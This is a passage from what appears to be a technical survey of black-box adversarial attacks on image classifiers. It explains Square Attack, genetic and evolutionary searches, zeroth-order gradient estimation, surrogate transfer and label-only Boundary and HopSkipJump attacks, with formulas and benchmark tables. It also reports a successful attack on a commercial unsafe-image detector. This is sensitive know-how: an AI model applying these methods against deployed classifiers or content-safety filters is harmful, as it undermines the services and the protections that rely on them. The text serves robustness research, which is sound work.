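Each of the first squares covers 5% of the picture, so it is about 50 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 picture. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the area halves after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 queries, and then four more times by query 8,000, when the squares are about 3 pixels wide. Large squares make quick progress at first, and smaller ones then refine the pattern. Shrinking the squares is similar to reducing the step size in a gradient attack.

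Throughout the search, every pixel is changed by the full budget unless that would push it outside the range from 0 to 1. The best change on the toy classifier has exactly this form, and researchers had already noticed that successful $\ell_\infty$ attacks on real networks usually do too. A new square can overwrite an old one, so the search can correct an early mistake. SimBA cannot, because it uses each direction only once.

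Andriushchenko and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on three ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images and a limit of 10,000 queries. They used the usual perturbation budget of 0.05, which produces visible changes, and a smaller one of 0.016 (4 of the 255 steps between black and white), which produces invisible changes.

| Network | Budget | Failure rate | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
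| VGG-16 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.05 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 |
| Inception v3 | 0.05 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| VGG-16 | 0.016 | 0.5% | 424 | 115 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.016 | 0.3% | 652 | 213 |
| Inception v3 | 0.016 | 5.4% | 1,013 | 391 |

The median of 1 for VGG-16 means the random stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. At the larger budget, SignHunter had the next lowest average and needed 1.8 to 3 times as many queries.

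The attack takes many more queries when it has to produce a chosen label. On Inception v3 with random targets and a budget of 0.05, Square Attack succeeded on every image, but the median rose from 24 queries without a target to 2,859. Ilyas and colleagues needed about four times as many, 11,550, with estimated gradients on the same network and budget, though on different images.

For targeted attacks, Andriushchenko and colleagues replaced the margin with cross-entropy because the margin took more queries. They suspect that with a thousand categories, the target's strongest competitor keeps changing, so a square that lowers one competitor's score may raise another's that an earlier square had lowered. Cross-entropy takes all the categories into account.

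Under an $\ell_2$ budget, all the pixels share one total, so Square Attack cannot push every square to the limit. It removes the change from one window and uses the freed budget in another. With a budget of 5, it failed on 7.1% of images on Inception v3, compared with 35.5% for SimBA with wave patterns, which stopped making progress once it had used up this budget. SimBA's lower average of 651 queries, compared with 1,100 for Square Attack, leaves out the many images on which SimBA failed. On images where both of these attacks and a third all succeeded, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. In targeted $\ell_2$ attacks, however, Square Attack failed more often, on 33.5% of images compared with 25.5% for SimBA.

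### What the squares exploit

Andriushchenko and colleagues changed parts of the attack's design one at a time to see which mattered, testing on ResNet-50 with a budget of 0.05. Every version succeeded on all 1,000 images.

| Shape of each change | Random signs | Start | Average queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
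| Square | One per pixel and channel | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Square | One for the whole square | Stripes | 129 | 18 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The simplest version, which changes scattered pixels and chooses their signs separately, needed 401 queries on average. Random search therefore works on this network without any knowledge of images, and the full design reduces the average number of queries by a factor of about 5.5.

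The square shape suits convolutional networks, whose first layer slides small square filters over the picture. A filter's output can change most when every pixel under the filter changes. A 10-by-10 square of changed pixels completely covers 64 positions of a 3-by-3 filter, while a 4-by-25 rectangle, with the same area, covers only 46, and a hundred scattered pixels cover hardly any. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that a square, or the nearest shape to one, covers the most positions for a given number of pixels.

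Using a single sign for each channel works for the same reason as the blocks on the toy classifier. If the slopes in a square of side $h$ all have the same sign and size, the effect of a uniform change is proportional to $h^2$, while that of separate random signs is proportional only to $h$. Using one sign for all three colour channels, however, raised the average number of queries from 73 to 129.

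The stripes also exploit convolutional networks' particular sensitivity to fine, regular patterns. Replacing them with random noise more than doubled the median but raised the average by only a quarter, so the stripes help most with easy images. An attacker who has a gradient, from either the model itself or a substitute, can start closer still. In *Random Directional Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2019) began hill climbing from the gradient direction and then rotated random parts of it. In one of their examples, a direction 36° away from the gradient worked where FGSM had failed.

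If Square Attack is fast largely because of how networks process neighbouring pixels, it should do worse when the attacker searches over something else. In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran six score-based attacks in the compressed representation that an image generator uses, decoding the result into a picture for each query. With at most 360 queries per image, Square Attack reduced the average accuracy of eleven classifiers to 37.7%, while two attacks that estimate gradients reduced it to 21.3% and 24.2%. SimBA left it at 79.6%. Chen and colleagues conclude that changing all the coordinates at once works better in this setting. The small query limit probably contributed to SimBA's poor result, because SimBA changes one coordinate at a time and 360 queries allow few changes.

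### Evolving a population of pictures

SimBA and Square Attack improve a single picture. A genetic algorithm instead keeps a population of candidates and combines the better ones. GenAttack, by Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, starts with several copies of the original, each with different random noise inside the $\ell_\infty$ budget. It then queries the model on every copy and measures its fitness as

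$$F(x') = \log p_t(x') - \log \sum_{j \neq t} p_j(x'),$$

which rises as the target gains probability and the other categories lose it. If the fittest copy already has the target label, the attack is over. Otherwise, GenAttack builds the next generation in three steps:

1. Selection: keep the fittest copy unchanged, so that the best result never gets worse, and choose pairs of parents at random, with fitter copies more likely to be chosen.
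2. Crossover: make a child from each pair by taking every pixel value from one parent or the other.
3. Mutation: add random noise to a few of the child's pixel values, and then move any value that is outside the budget back inside it.

(The crossover is meant to take more pixels from the fitter parent. The paper's formula gives the first parent a share of $F_1/(F_1+F_2)$, but fitness is negative until the target's probability passes one half, and with two negative values this favours the weaker parent. It is presumably a slip.)

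On the toy classifier, the margins of the first generation would differ from −2 by only about 0.017, because each copy differs from the original only by random noise. If a child takes half its pixels from each parent, its expected margin is the average of theirs, so crossover alone makes no progress on a linear model. But individual children are somewhat better or worse than that average, and selection favours the better ones. Mutation adds new values that neither parent had.

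Alzantot and colleagues report that GenAttack succeeded in targeted attacks with 2,126 times fewer queries than ZOO, an earlier attack, on MNIST, 2,568 times fewer on CIFAR-10 and 237 times fewer on Inception v3, where they also searched over fewer dimensions. ZOO is an easy baseline to beat because it estimates slopes one pixel value at a time and uses two queries for each, and an Inception v3 image has 268,203 pixel values.

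An attack that evolves a population uses a query for every member of every generation. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared Square Attack with DFO-CMA, a later evolutionary attack that also changes square tiles. In untargeted attacks, DFO-CMA needed 3 to 7 times as many queries on average as Square Attack. The gap was smaller in targeted attacks on Inception v3, where DFO-CMA averaged 6,662 queries and Square Attack averaged 4,584, and both succeeded on every image.

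### The evolved fooling images of 2014

Evolutionary search had already produced images that fooled networks before these attacks existed. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used it to see what a network would accept as a starfish or a baseball. Their search used the same kind of trial and selection, but it did not start from a photograph and had no perturbation budget, so the results are not adversarial examples in the sense of altered inputs.

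Their algorithm kept the best picture found so far for each category. In each round it picked one of these pictures, changed it at random and queried the network with the result. If the new picture scored higher than the current best for any category, it replaced that picture. A picture that began as a candidate for one category could therefore end up as the best for another.

Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways of describing a picture, which gave very different results. In the first, they listed every pixel value separately, started from random noise and mutated the values independently. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced pictures that looked like static but that a handwritten-digit network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. The method mostly failed on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59%, although 45 of the 1,000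 categories had a picture with at least 99% confidence.

The second used a small network that took a pixel's coordinates and returned its colour, so one mutation could alter the whole picture. The results tended to have symmetry and repeated patterns. After only 5,000 generations, the median confidence on AlexNet was 88.11%. Changing many pixels together also made the search much faster in Square Attack. The weakest results were for dogs and cats. One explanation Nguyen and colleagues offer is that ImageNet has many similar breeds, so a picture has to score high for one breed and low for all the others.

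They also made fooling images by gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture with a little noise and following the gradient until the network's confidence reached 99.99%. The three methods gave three different kinds of picture:

- Evolving separate pixels gave irregular static.
- Evolving patterns gave bold, regular designs, often with a recognisable detail of the category, such as red stitching on white for a baseball.
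- Gradient ascent gave mostly unrecognisable images with blurry traces of the category, which became clearer when Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty on large pixel values, at a small cost in confidence.

How the attacker represents the picture and where the search starts affect the result at least as much as whether the attacker uses a gradient. The two kinds of evolved picture differ as visibly from each other as they do from the gradient-ascent pictures, although the same search produced both. Gradient ascent also started from a different picture, so the differences aren't due only to the choice between evolution and gradients.

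### Learning from the changes that fail

Hill climbing wastes information because it discards the result of every change it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) introduces an attack called RIBA, which stores the result of every query, good or bad, and trains a very small network, the critic, to predict the score of any change. A second component, the actor, holds an average and a spread for each pixel value and draws the next change from them. After each query, RIBA updates the critic 40 times and the actor 120 times. The actor improves by following the critic's gradient, which requires no queries. RIBA therefore falls somewhere between search and gradient attacks, since it follows the gradient of a model trained on its own query results.

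Krone and colleagues compared the three attacks in the untargeted $\ell_\infty$ setting, allowing perturbations of up to 0.031 on CIFAR-10 and 0.05 on ImageNet. The table gives the median number of queries, with the average in brackets.

| Network and images | SimBA | Square Attack | RIBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 116 (233) | 67 (147) | 50 (107) |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 1,021 (1,567) | 31 (221) | 66 (239) |
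| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 690 (1,154) | 102 (204) | 79 (311) |

RIBA and Square Attack both succeeded on at least 99% of images in every test, while SimBA succeeded on 80% to 85% on ImageNet. RIBA's median query count was about a quarter lower than Square Attack's on ResNet-18 and on the vision transformer ViT-B/16, but more than twice as high on Inception v3. Its average was lower only on ResNet-18, the network Krone and colleagues used to tune its settings. On the hardest 5% of images for Inception v3, however, RIBA averaged 2,069 queries and Square Attack 2,779. RIBA came seven years after Square Attack, and its improvement is modest and depends on the network.

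Krone and colleagues suggest that Square Attack's stripes work less well on transformers, which do not slide filters over the picture. The attack's higher median on ViT-B/16 fits this explanation, but its average was slightly lower there than on Inception v3, so the squares themselves still seem to work.

The choice of objective changed RIBA's query count by more than the gap between RIBA and Square Attack. RIBA uses the difference between the logarithms of two probabilities, which equals the logit margin. Without the logarithm, its average on ResNet-18 rose from 107 queries to 579. Carlini and Wagner had found the same weakness in probabilities when they followed the true gradient. SimBA avoids this problem because it checks only whether a probability has gone up or down. Raising a probability also raises its logarithm, so SimBA would keep the same changes with either objective, as long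 as the service reports enough decimal places to show them.

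## Estimating the gradient from the model's scores

SimBA and Square Attack use the score only to decide whether to keep a change. But the amount the score rises or falls also shows how steep the slope is in the direction of that change. An attacker who measures the slope in enough directions can estimate the gradient and run PGD without the model's weights.

### One pixel value at a time

The simplest way to measure a slope is to change one pixel value slightly and see how much the score moves. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, query the model twice for each value, once with it slightly higher and once with it slightly lower:

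$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here $f$ is the attacker's objective, $e_i$ changes only pixel value $i$, and $h$ is 0.0001. Measuring $f$ on both sides makes the estimate more accurate on a curved function, because the error shrinks with $h^2$ instead of $h$. The attack uses the Carlini-Wagner objective for $f$, computed from the logarithms of the model's probabilities.

One full gradient of Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries this way, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. ZOO uses fewer queries per step by picking 128 pixel values at random, estimating their slopes and updating only those before picking again. On the small images of CIFAR-10, its targeted attacks succeeded 96.8% of the time with an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.40, close to the 100% and 0.38 of the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses the model's weights.

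The attack was much harder on ImageNet. Chen and colleagues searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the picture, which reduced the number of values to search to 3,072. Untargeted attacks succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images within 384,000 queries per image, with changes about three times as large as those of the white-box attack. They also chose one especially hard targeted attack, making the model label a bagel as a grand piano. It took 15,227 rounds, or about 3.9 million queries.

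### Random directions

Natural evolution strategies (NES) change every pixel at once. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with one Gaussian number per pixel value, and queries the picture shifted along $u$ and then shifted the opposite way. Ilyas and colleagues average the results over $q$ directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i) - f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

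where $\sigma$, the smoothing radius, sets the size of the shifts. Suppose the toy classifier's slope along $u$ is 0.7. With $\sigma = 0.001$, the two queries return margins of −1.9993 and −2.0007. Their difference divided by 0.002 is 0.7, so the attacker adds $0.7u$ to the sum. If the slope were −0.7, the attacker would add $-0.7u$ instead.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which Spall introduced in 1992, uses the same formula but draws +1 or −1 for each pixel value instead of a Gaussian number. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018), Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used SPSA to attack defences that hide their gradients. They think the choice between SPSA, NES and ZOO matters relatively little.

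With either kind of direction, the attack is PGD with an estimate in place of the true gradient:

1. Draw $q$ random directions.
2. Query the two shifted pictures for each direction and compute $\hat g$.
3. Take a small sign step along $\hat g$ and project the picture as usual.
4. Repeat until the model gives the target label.

This attack took Ilyas and colleagues a median of 11,550 queries on Inception v3 with random targets. That is enough to test about 5,800 directions, for a picture with 268,203 values. With the same number of queries, ZOO could measure the slope for about 2% of those values, once each.

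### What the smoothing radius does

The NES estimate is not aimed at the exact slope at the picture. If the attacker could average over every possible direction, the result would be the gradient of

$$F_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x+\sigma u)\big],$$

which is the average score of the pictures around $x$. Moving $x$ slightly moves this whole cloud of pictures, and differentiating the Gaussian density gives $\nabla F_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\mathbb{E}_u[f(x+\sigma u)\,u]$. Pairing each $u$ with $-u$ leaves this average unchanged but makes the estimate less noisy.

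The averaging radius $\sigma$ matters when the score has small ripples. Suppose that brightening one pixel by $s$ changes the margin by $s + 0.1\sin(100s)$. The overall slope is 1, but the exact slope swings between −9 and 11. Averaging multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(100\sigma)^2/2}$. With $\sigma = 0.001$, over 99% of the ripple remains, and an attacker can get stuck in one of its dips. With $\sigma = 0.05$, the ripple practically disappears and the slope is almost exactly 1 everywhere. However, a large radius can also average away a narrow region where the attack would have succeeded.

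If the radius is too small, rounding can erase the change. A service that stores pixels in 256 levels, for example, would erase ZOO's change of 0.0001, which is about a fortieth of one level. Rounding the scores has a similar effect. In *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, Bhagoji, He and colleagues rounded the probabilities to two decimal places, and none of their gradient-estimation attacks then succeeded more than 28% of the time. They didn't adjust the attack's settings, however, and a larger radius might have recovered some of the lost signal.

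### How accurate the estimate is

On a linear function smoothing changes nothing, and the only error comes from using too few directions. Each term in the NES sum contains the true gradient plus noise spread over all $d$ pixel values. The squared length of this noise is about $d$ times that of the gradient, and averaging over $q$ directions divides it by $q$. The squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is therefore about

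$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{1}{1 + d/q} = \frac{q}{q+d}.$$

In *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, Cheng, Dong and colleagues derive an error formula that gives almost the same result, $q/(q+d-1)$, for random directions of equal length. Their attacks use 50 directions per step. The table shows that 50 directions recover little of the gradient for a large picture.

| Picture | Values, $d$ | Cosine with 50 directions | Directions needed for a cosine of 0.5 |
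|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.127 | 1,024 |
| Toy classifier | 10,000 | 0.071 | 3,333 |
| Inception v3 | 268,203 | 0.014 | 89,401 |

For a single sign step at the full budget to succeed on the toy classifier, about five sixths of the signs must be right, as with a random jump. Each estimated slope is the true one, 0.01 in size, plus noise with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt q$. The expected share of correct signs is then $\Phi(\sqrt{q/d})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This reaches five sixths at about 9,400 directions, which take 18,700 queries with two-sided differences. One-sided differences would need half as many queries, because they are exact on a linear function. SimBA took about 10,000 queries.

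Real attacks often need far fewer directions because they have more budget than they need. If the toy picture started at a margin of −0.3 instead of −2, the attacker would need only 55% of the signs to be right, which would take about 160 random directions. Measuring one pixel at a time would take 1,000 pixels. Random directions do better here because they give a rough estimate for every pixel, so the attacker can use the $\ell_\infty$ budget across the whole picture instead of only on the few pixels whose slopes were measured exactly. When the attack needs most of the budget, measuring individual pixels does better. Starting from −2, it takes 6,667 pixels, compared with 9,400 random directions.

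Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, found that attacks can also succeed with very poor gradient estimates. They gave FGSM the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of pixel values and random signs for the rest, so about 60% of the signs were correct. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.05, this single step made the classifier mislabel more than 60% of 1,000 ImageNet images. The attack was untargeted, and forcing a chosen label would presumably require a better estimate.

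### Does the cost depend on the size of the image?

Some papers claim that the number of queries needed with random directions does not depend on image size. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes this claim for an attack on DeepSeek-OCR, a model that converts pictures of documents into text. The attack uses four directions per step for 20 steps, or at most 181 queries per page at any resolution.

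The attacker can fix the number of queries per step, but the estimate gets worse as the image grows. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels has 3 million values, and an estimate from four directions has a cosine of about 0.001 with the true gradient. On the toy classifier, the number of directions needed for a successful sign step is proportional to $d$, as long as the attack needs the same share of the budget. The total number of queries therefore depends on image size even when the number per step is fixed.

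None of the nine pages in Sun and colleagues' untargeted pilot met their criterion for success. This is weak evidence about image size, because the task was hard in other ways. The model returned text without scores, the attack had to survive JPEG compression, and the criterion required the new text to be at most 5% similar to the original output.

Bhagoji and colleagues also say that they decouple the number of queries from the number of pixels. One of their methods puts the pixel values into random groups of eight and measures one slope per group. This divides the number of queries by eight but leaves it proportional to image size. One estimate takes 196 queries on MNIST and 768 on CIFAR-10, whose images have about four times as many values. Their other method measures slopes only along the main patterns of variation in a set of similar images. The attacker can choose any number of patterns,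 but the researchers used 100 for MNIST and 400 for CIFAR-10, so the number of queries still grew roughly in proportion to image size.

Grouping also loses accuracy. On the toy classifier, random groups of eight require 2,500 queries per estimate, but a full sign step gains only about 0.8 of the 2 that the attacker needs, because pixels in the same group often have opposite slopes. Repeating the process with new groups recovers some of the loss. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10, ten rounds of grouping used 7,680 queries and succeeded in 99% of untargeted attacks. SPSA succeeded in 88% with the same number of queries, but Bhagoji and colleagues found it much more sensitive to its settings.

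They also used random groups to attack Clarifai's detector of unsafe images, and succeeded on 20 of 21 images (95.2%) with around 200 queries each. A rough gradient estimate was evidently good enough, since the detector had only two categories and the attack could change each pixel by a fairly large amount (up to about 0.06).

### Reusing earlier steps and neighbouring pixels

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry prove that when $q$ is much smaller than $d$, the NES estimate is nearly equivalent to least squares, which is the best possible estimate if the attacker knows nothing about the gradient in advance. To save queries, the attacker therefore needs a prior, meaning some knowledge of what the gradient is likely to look like.

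They found two priors. The first is that the gradient usually changes little between steps. Along NES attacks on ImageNet images, gradients at successive steps had a cosine similarity of about 0.9. In Durgule's experiments, which used much larger steps, it was as low as 0.198 for one adversarially trained model, so this prior would help less there. The second is that neighbouring slopes are similar, which Square Attack also exploits. Replacing the gradient with its average over square tiles keeps much of its direction.

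Their attack uses both priors in a bandit algorithm, which learns only from the results of its own choices. The attacker keeps a running guess $v$ of the gradient and improves it with two queries per round. One query shifts the picture along $v$ plus a small random direction, and the other shifts it along $v$ minus that direction. If the first scores better, the attacker moves $v$ toward the random direction, and otherwise away from it. The attacker then moves the picture a small step along $v$ and starts the next round from the updated guess. To use the second prior, the attacker stores one value of $v$ per tile instead of one per pixel.

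Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry compared the methods in untargeted $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Inception v3, using 10,000 images and at most 10,000 queries for each.

| Attack | Failure rate | Average queries | Average on images where NES succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandit, earlier steps only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandit, earlier steps and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

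On the images where NES succeeded, the bandit attack used 30% fewer queries than NES by reusing earlier steps, and 59% fewer when it also used tiles. The first average doesn't show this reduction because it includes harder images on which only the bandit attack succeeded.

### Searching a smaller space

Tiles are one way to search a subspace, a limited set of patterns that the attacker can combine. With $r$ patterns instead of $d$ pixel values, the squared cosine becomes about

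$$\cos^2 \approx A^2\,\frac{q}{q+r},$$

where $A^2$ is the share of the gradient's squared length that lies within the subspace. The smaller space makes the estimate less noisy, but the attacker loses whatever part of the gradient lies outside it.

Cheng and colleagues use a subspace of 50 by 50 colour tiles, which has 7,500 dimensions. With 50 directions on Inception v3, this makes the second factor about 36 times larger, so the subspace helps if it contains more than about 2.8% of the gradient's squared length. A random subspace of the same size would contain 2.8% on average, so it would not help. The savings come from choosing patterns that suit the gradient, and smooth patterns suit it because neighbouring slopes are similar. In their untargeted attacks, the tiles reduced the average number of queries from 1,309 to 910.

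A small subspace may also contain no adversarial example. In the ZOO experiment, even an untargeted attack on the bagel picture had failed with 32 by 32 patterns. Chen and colleagues began the targeted attack at that size and then enlarged the pattern to 64 by 64 and 128 by 128. When they searched the large space from the start, progress was very slow and the attack failed.

### Borrowing a gradient from another model

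An attacker can also compute the gradient of a similar model, the surrogate, and use it as a first guess. Cheng and colleagues tilt their random directions toward the surrogate's gradient and use the target model's scores to correct the guess. Each direction is

$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\,v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\,(I - vv^\top)\,\xi_i,$$

where $v$ is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1 and $\xi_i$ is a random direction of length 1. The matrix in brackets removes the part of $\xi_i$ that lies along $v$. With $\lambda = 1$ the attacker relies entirely on the surrogate, and with a $\lambda$ near zero almost entirely on random directions.

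The best $\lambda$ depends on the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's, which takes only a few queries to estimate. Under their formula, an attacker using 50 directions on Inception v3 should use the surrogate's gradient alone once this cosine exceeds about 0.02. The threshold is low because a gradient estimated from 50 random directions has a cosine of only 0.014 with the target's gradient.

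The tests used 1,000 ImageNet images and untargeted $\ell_2$ attacks, with a ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a limit of 10,000 queries. The table gives the average number of queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

| Method | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,718 (95.5%) | 1,081 (98.7%) | 969 (98.4%) |
| Bandit, earlier steps and tiles | 874 (97.2%) | 278 (94.9%) | 512 (96.8%) |
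| Random directions of equal length | 1,309 (97.7%) | 935 (99.8%) | 809 (99.5%) |
| The same with tiles | 910 (99.1%) | 464 (100.0%) | 521 (99.8%) |
| The same with a surrogate | 745 (98.1%) | 521 (99.8%) | 452 (99.6%) |
| The same with both | 649 (99.1%) | 370 (99.7%) | 352 (99.6%) |

The surrogate and the tiles each save queries, and together they save more. The surrogate helps most at the start, because its gradient becomes less similar to the target model's as the attack proceeds. On VGG-16, the bandit attack uses the fewest queries on average, but it fails on about 5% of images.

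If the surrogate is similar enough, the attacker may not need queries at all. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, created untargeted adversarial examples on a ResNet-50 and tried them on other models, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of about 0.06. These are the success rates for four versions of the sign method:

| Attack on the surrogate | ResNet-50 itself | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
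|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGSM) | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| Ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% |
| Ten steps with momentum and averaging | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% |

Taking more steps made the attack much stronger on the surrogate but weaker on the other models, probably because the later steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. The last version averages the gradient over nearby images, much as a smoothing radius does. It transferred best of the four, but still failed on about two thirds of images for ViT, whose design differs most from the surrogate's.

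Targeted attacks are even harder to transfer. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, attacks transferred from a substitute model produced the chosen label at most 11.5% of the time, while ZOO, which queries the real model, produced it 96.8% of the time.

### Better directions and the debate over scale

Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, looked for the random directions that minimise the variance of the gradient estimate when the shifts are very small. They found that it is enough either for all the directions to have the same length, as in SPSA, or for the score to have the same slope along each of them, apart from its sign.

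Gaussian directions meet neither condition because their lengths vary, but this hardly matters for images. By Ma and Huang's formulas, Gaussian directions multiply the main error term by $(d+2)/d$, an increase of 0.02% on the toy classifier and less than 0.001% on Inception v3.

The second condition is newer and may be more useful. It makes the estimate more accurate along pixels with steep slopes, although the attacker must first use queries to estimate a rough gradient and find them. The total error still grows with $d$, so the gain should be largest when a few slopes are much steeper than the rest. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry knew of no such sparsity in image gradients, and Ma and Huang tested their method on synthetic problems and language-model training, not on image attacks.

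Researchers also disagree about how far gradient estimation can scale. Critics point out that the variance of the estimates grows with the number of dimensions. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept this for the standard estimators but argue that the methods are "underexplored, not underpowered". They recommend searching in well-chosen subspaces and counting the queries needed for each reduction in variance. Of ten recent papers they reviewed, nine worked on better directions, but only one fully considered the trade-off between variance and queries.

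This debate is mainly about training large models, where $d$ is the number of weights. Liu and colleagues describe images as relatively low-dimensional and count black-box attacks among the method's early successes. They also recommend a check that would suit image attacks, which is to run the same method with exact slopes along the random directions. This requires access to the model. If that version succeeds where the query-based one fails, the score differences are the problem. If both fail, more precise scores will not help, and the attacker needs more directions or better ones.

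## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Hill climbing needs a number that changes when the input changes slightly, and a small change to the input almost never changes the label. On the toy classifier, one of SimBA's single-pixel steps is far too small to raise the margin from −2 to zero, so the label stays the same whether the pixel gets brighter or darker, and SimBA would reject every change it tried. Gradient estimation also fails, because the difference between two identical labels is zero.

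An attacker can build a substitute score from the labels the model gives to many noisy copies of the picture. Ilyas and colleagues did this, which helps explain why their label-only attack took millions of queries. It takes fewer queries to start from a picture that already has the target label and move it toward the original. The attacker can then work on reducing the distance to the original, which can be calculated without querying the model, and needs the model only to check that the picture still has the target label.

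### The Boundary Attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, made this approach work on ImageNet networks. Their targeted attack starts from any picture that the model assigns to the target category, and their untargeted attack starts from random noise. Each round has three steps:

1. Draw a random direction and take a small step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
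2. Query the model. If the picture has lost the target label, undo the step and draw again.
3. Otherwise, take a small step toward the original and query again. Keep the new picture if it still has the target label.

A good sideways step moves the picture deeper into the target category's region, which leaves room for the step toward the original. The attack adjusts both step sizes as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half the sideways steps should keep the label. If far fewer do, the boundary probably curves within the length of a step, so the attack shortens the step. If half or more do, it lengthens the step. It also shortens the steps toward the original when too few of them keep the label, and it has converged once their length is close to zero.

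The Boundary Attack's final pictures are nearly as close to the original as those from a gradient attack. In targeted attacks, its median $\ell_2$ distance was about 5% larger than the Carlini-Wagner attack's on CIFAR-10, 16% larger on MNIST and 32% larger on VGG-19, an ImageNet network. The difference in computation is much greater. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack averaged 1.2 million queries, while Carlini-Wagner used 16,000 forward passes and 16,000 backward passes. Many of the Boundary Attack's queries go toward refinements that nobody would see. In one targeted example, a picture that began as a Dalmatian would look like a tiger cat to people after about 10,000 queries, although the model still labelled it a Dalmatian.

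The choice of random directions matters here as much as it does in Square Attack. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) replaced independent pixel noise with smooth patterns in targeted attacks on a competition's leading defended models, using 1,000 queries per image. This reduced the median distance from the original image by 25%. Also biasing the directions toward a surrogate model's gradient brought the total reduction to 53%.

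### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every sideways step that loses the label, although those failures also help to show which way the boundary faces. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use the failures and the successes together:

1. Run a binary search along the line between the current picture and the original, and stop just on the target side of the boundary.
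2. Query the model on many slightly shifted copies of this picture and use their labels to estimate the direction in which the margin rises fastest.
3. Step in that direction, halving the step until the picture has the target label. Then return to the first step.

With $B$ random directions $u_b$ of length 1 and a small probe size $\delta$, the estimate in the second step is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b,$$

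where $\phi$ is +1 if the shifted picture has the target label and −1 if it does not. At the boundary the margin is zero, so the label shows whether a shift raised or lowered it. The attacker adds the directions that raised the margin and subtracts those that lowered it, and the sideways parts mostly cancel.

This works only near the boundary. On the toy classifier, a probe of length 0.1 in a random direction typically moves the margin by 0.001. If the picture's margin is 0.01, nearly every probe returns the target label, so $\phi$ is almost always 1 and the estimate is roughly an average of random directions. Chen and colleagues prove that for a picture exactly on the boundary, the expected estimate points along the true gradient as $\delta$ shrinks to zero. A binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so they subtract the average of $\phi$ from each value, which reduces the noise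 when one label is more common than the other.

At the boundary, a label is worth almost as much as a score. If the boundary is flat, the squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about

$$\cos^2 \approx \frac{B}{B + \tfrac{\pi}{2}d},$$

compared with $q/(q+d)$ for estimates from scores. A cosine of 0.5 on the toy classifier takes about 5,200 queries with labels and about 6,700 with two-sided score differences, which need fewer directions but use two queries for each. Label-only attacks still cost more overall, because they start from a distant picture and have to follow a curved boundary back toward the original, with a new estimate at every stop.

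Chen and colleagues set the probe size to the current distance from the original divided by the number of pixel values. For a toy picture with 10,000 pixel values at a distance of 40, the probe size is 0.004, or about 0.00004 per pixel. If a service rounded the pixels, it would erase changes this small, as it would ZOO's, and an attacker would need larger probes.

They compared the two attacks on a ResNet-50 with 100 ImageNet photographs. The table gives the median $\ell_2$ distance from the original after a fixed number of queries.

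| Attack | Goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | Untargeted | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| HopSkipJump | Untargeted | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
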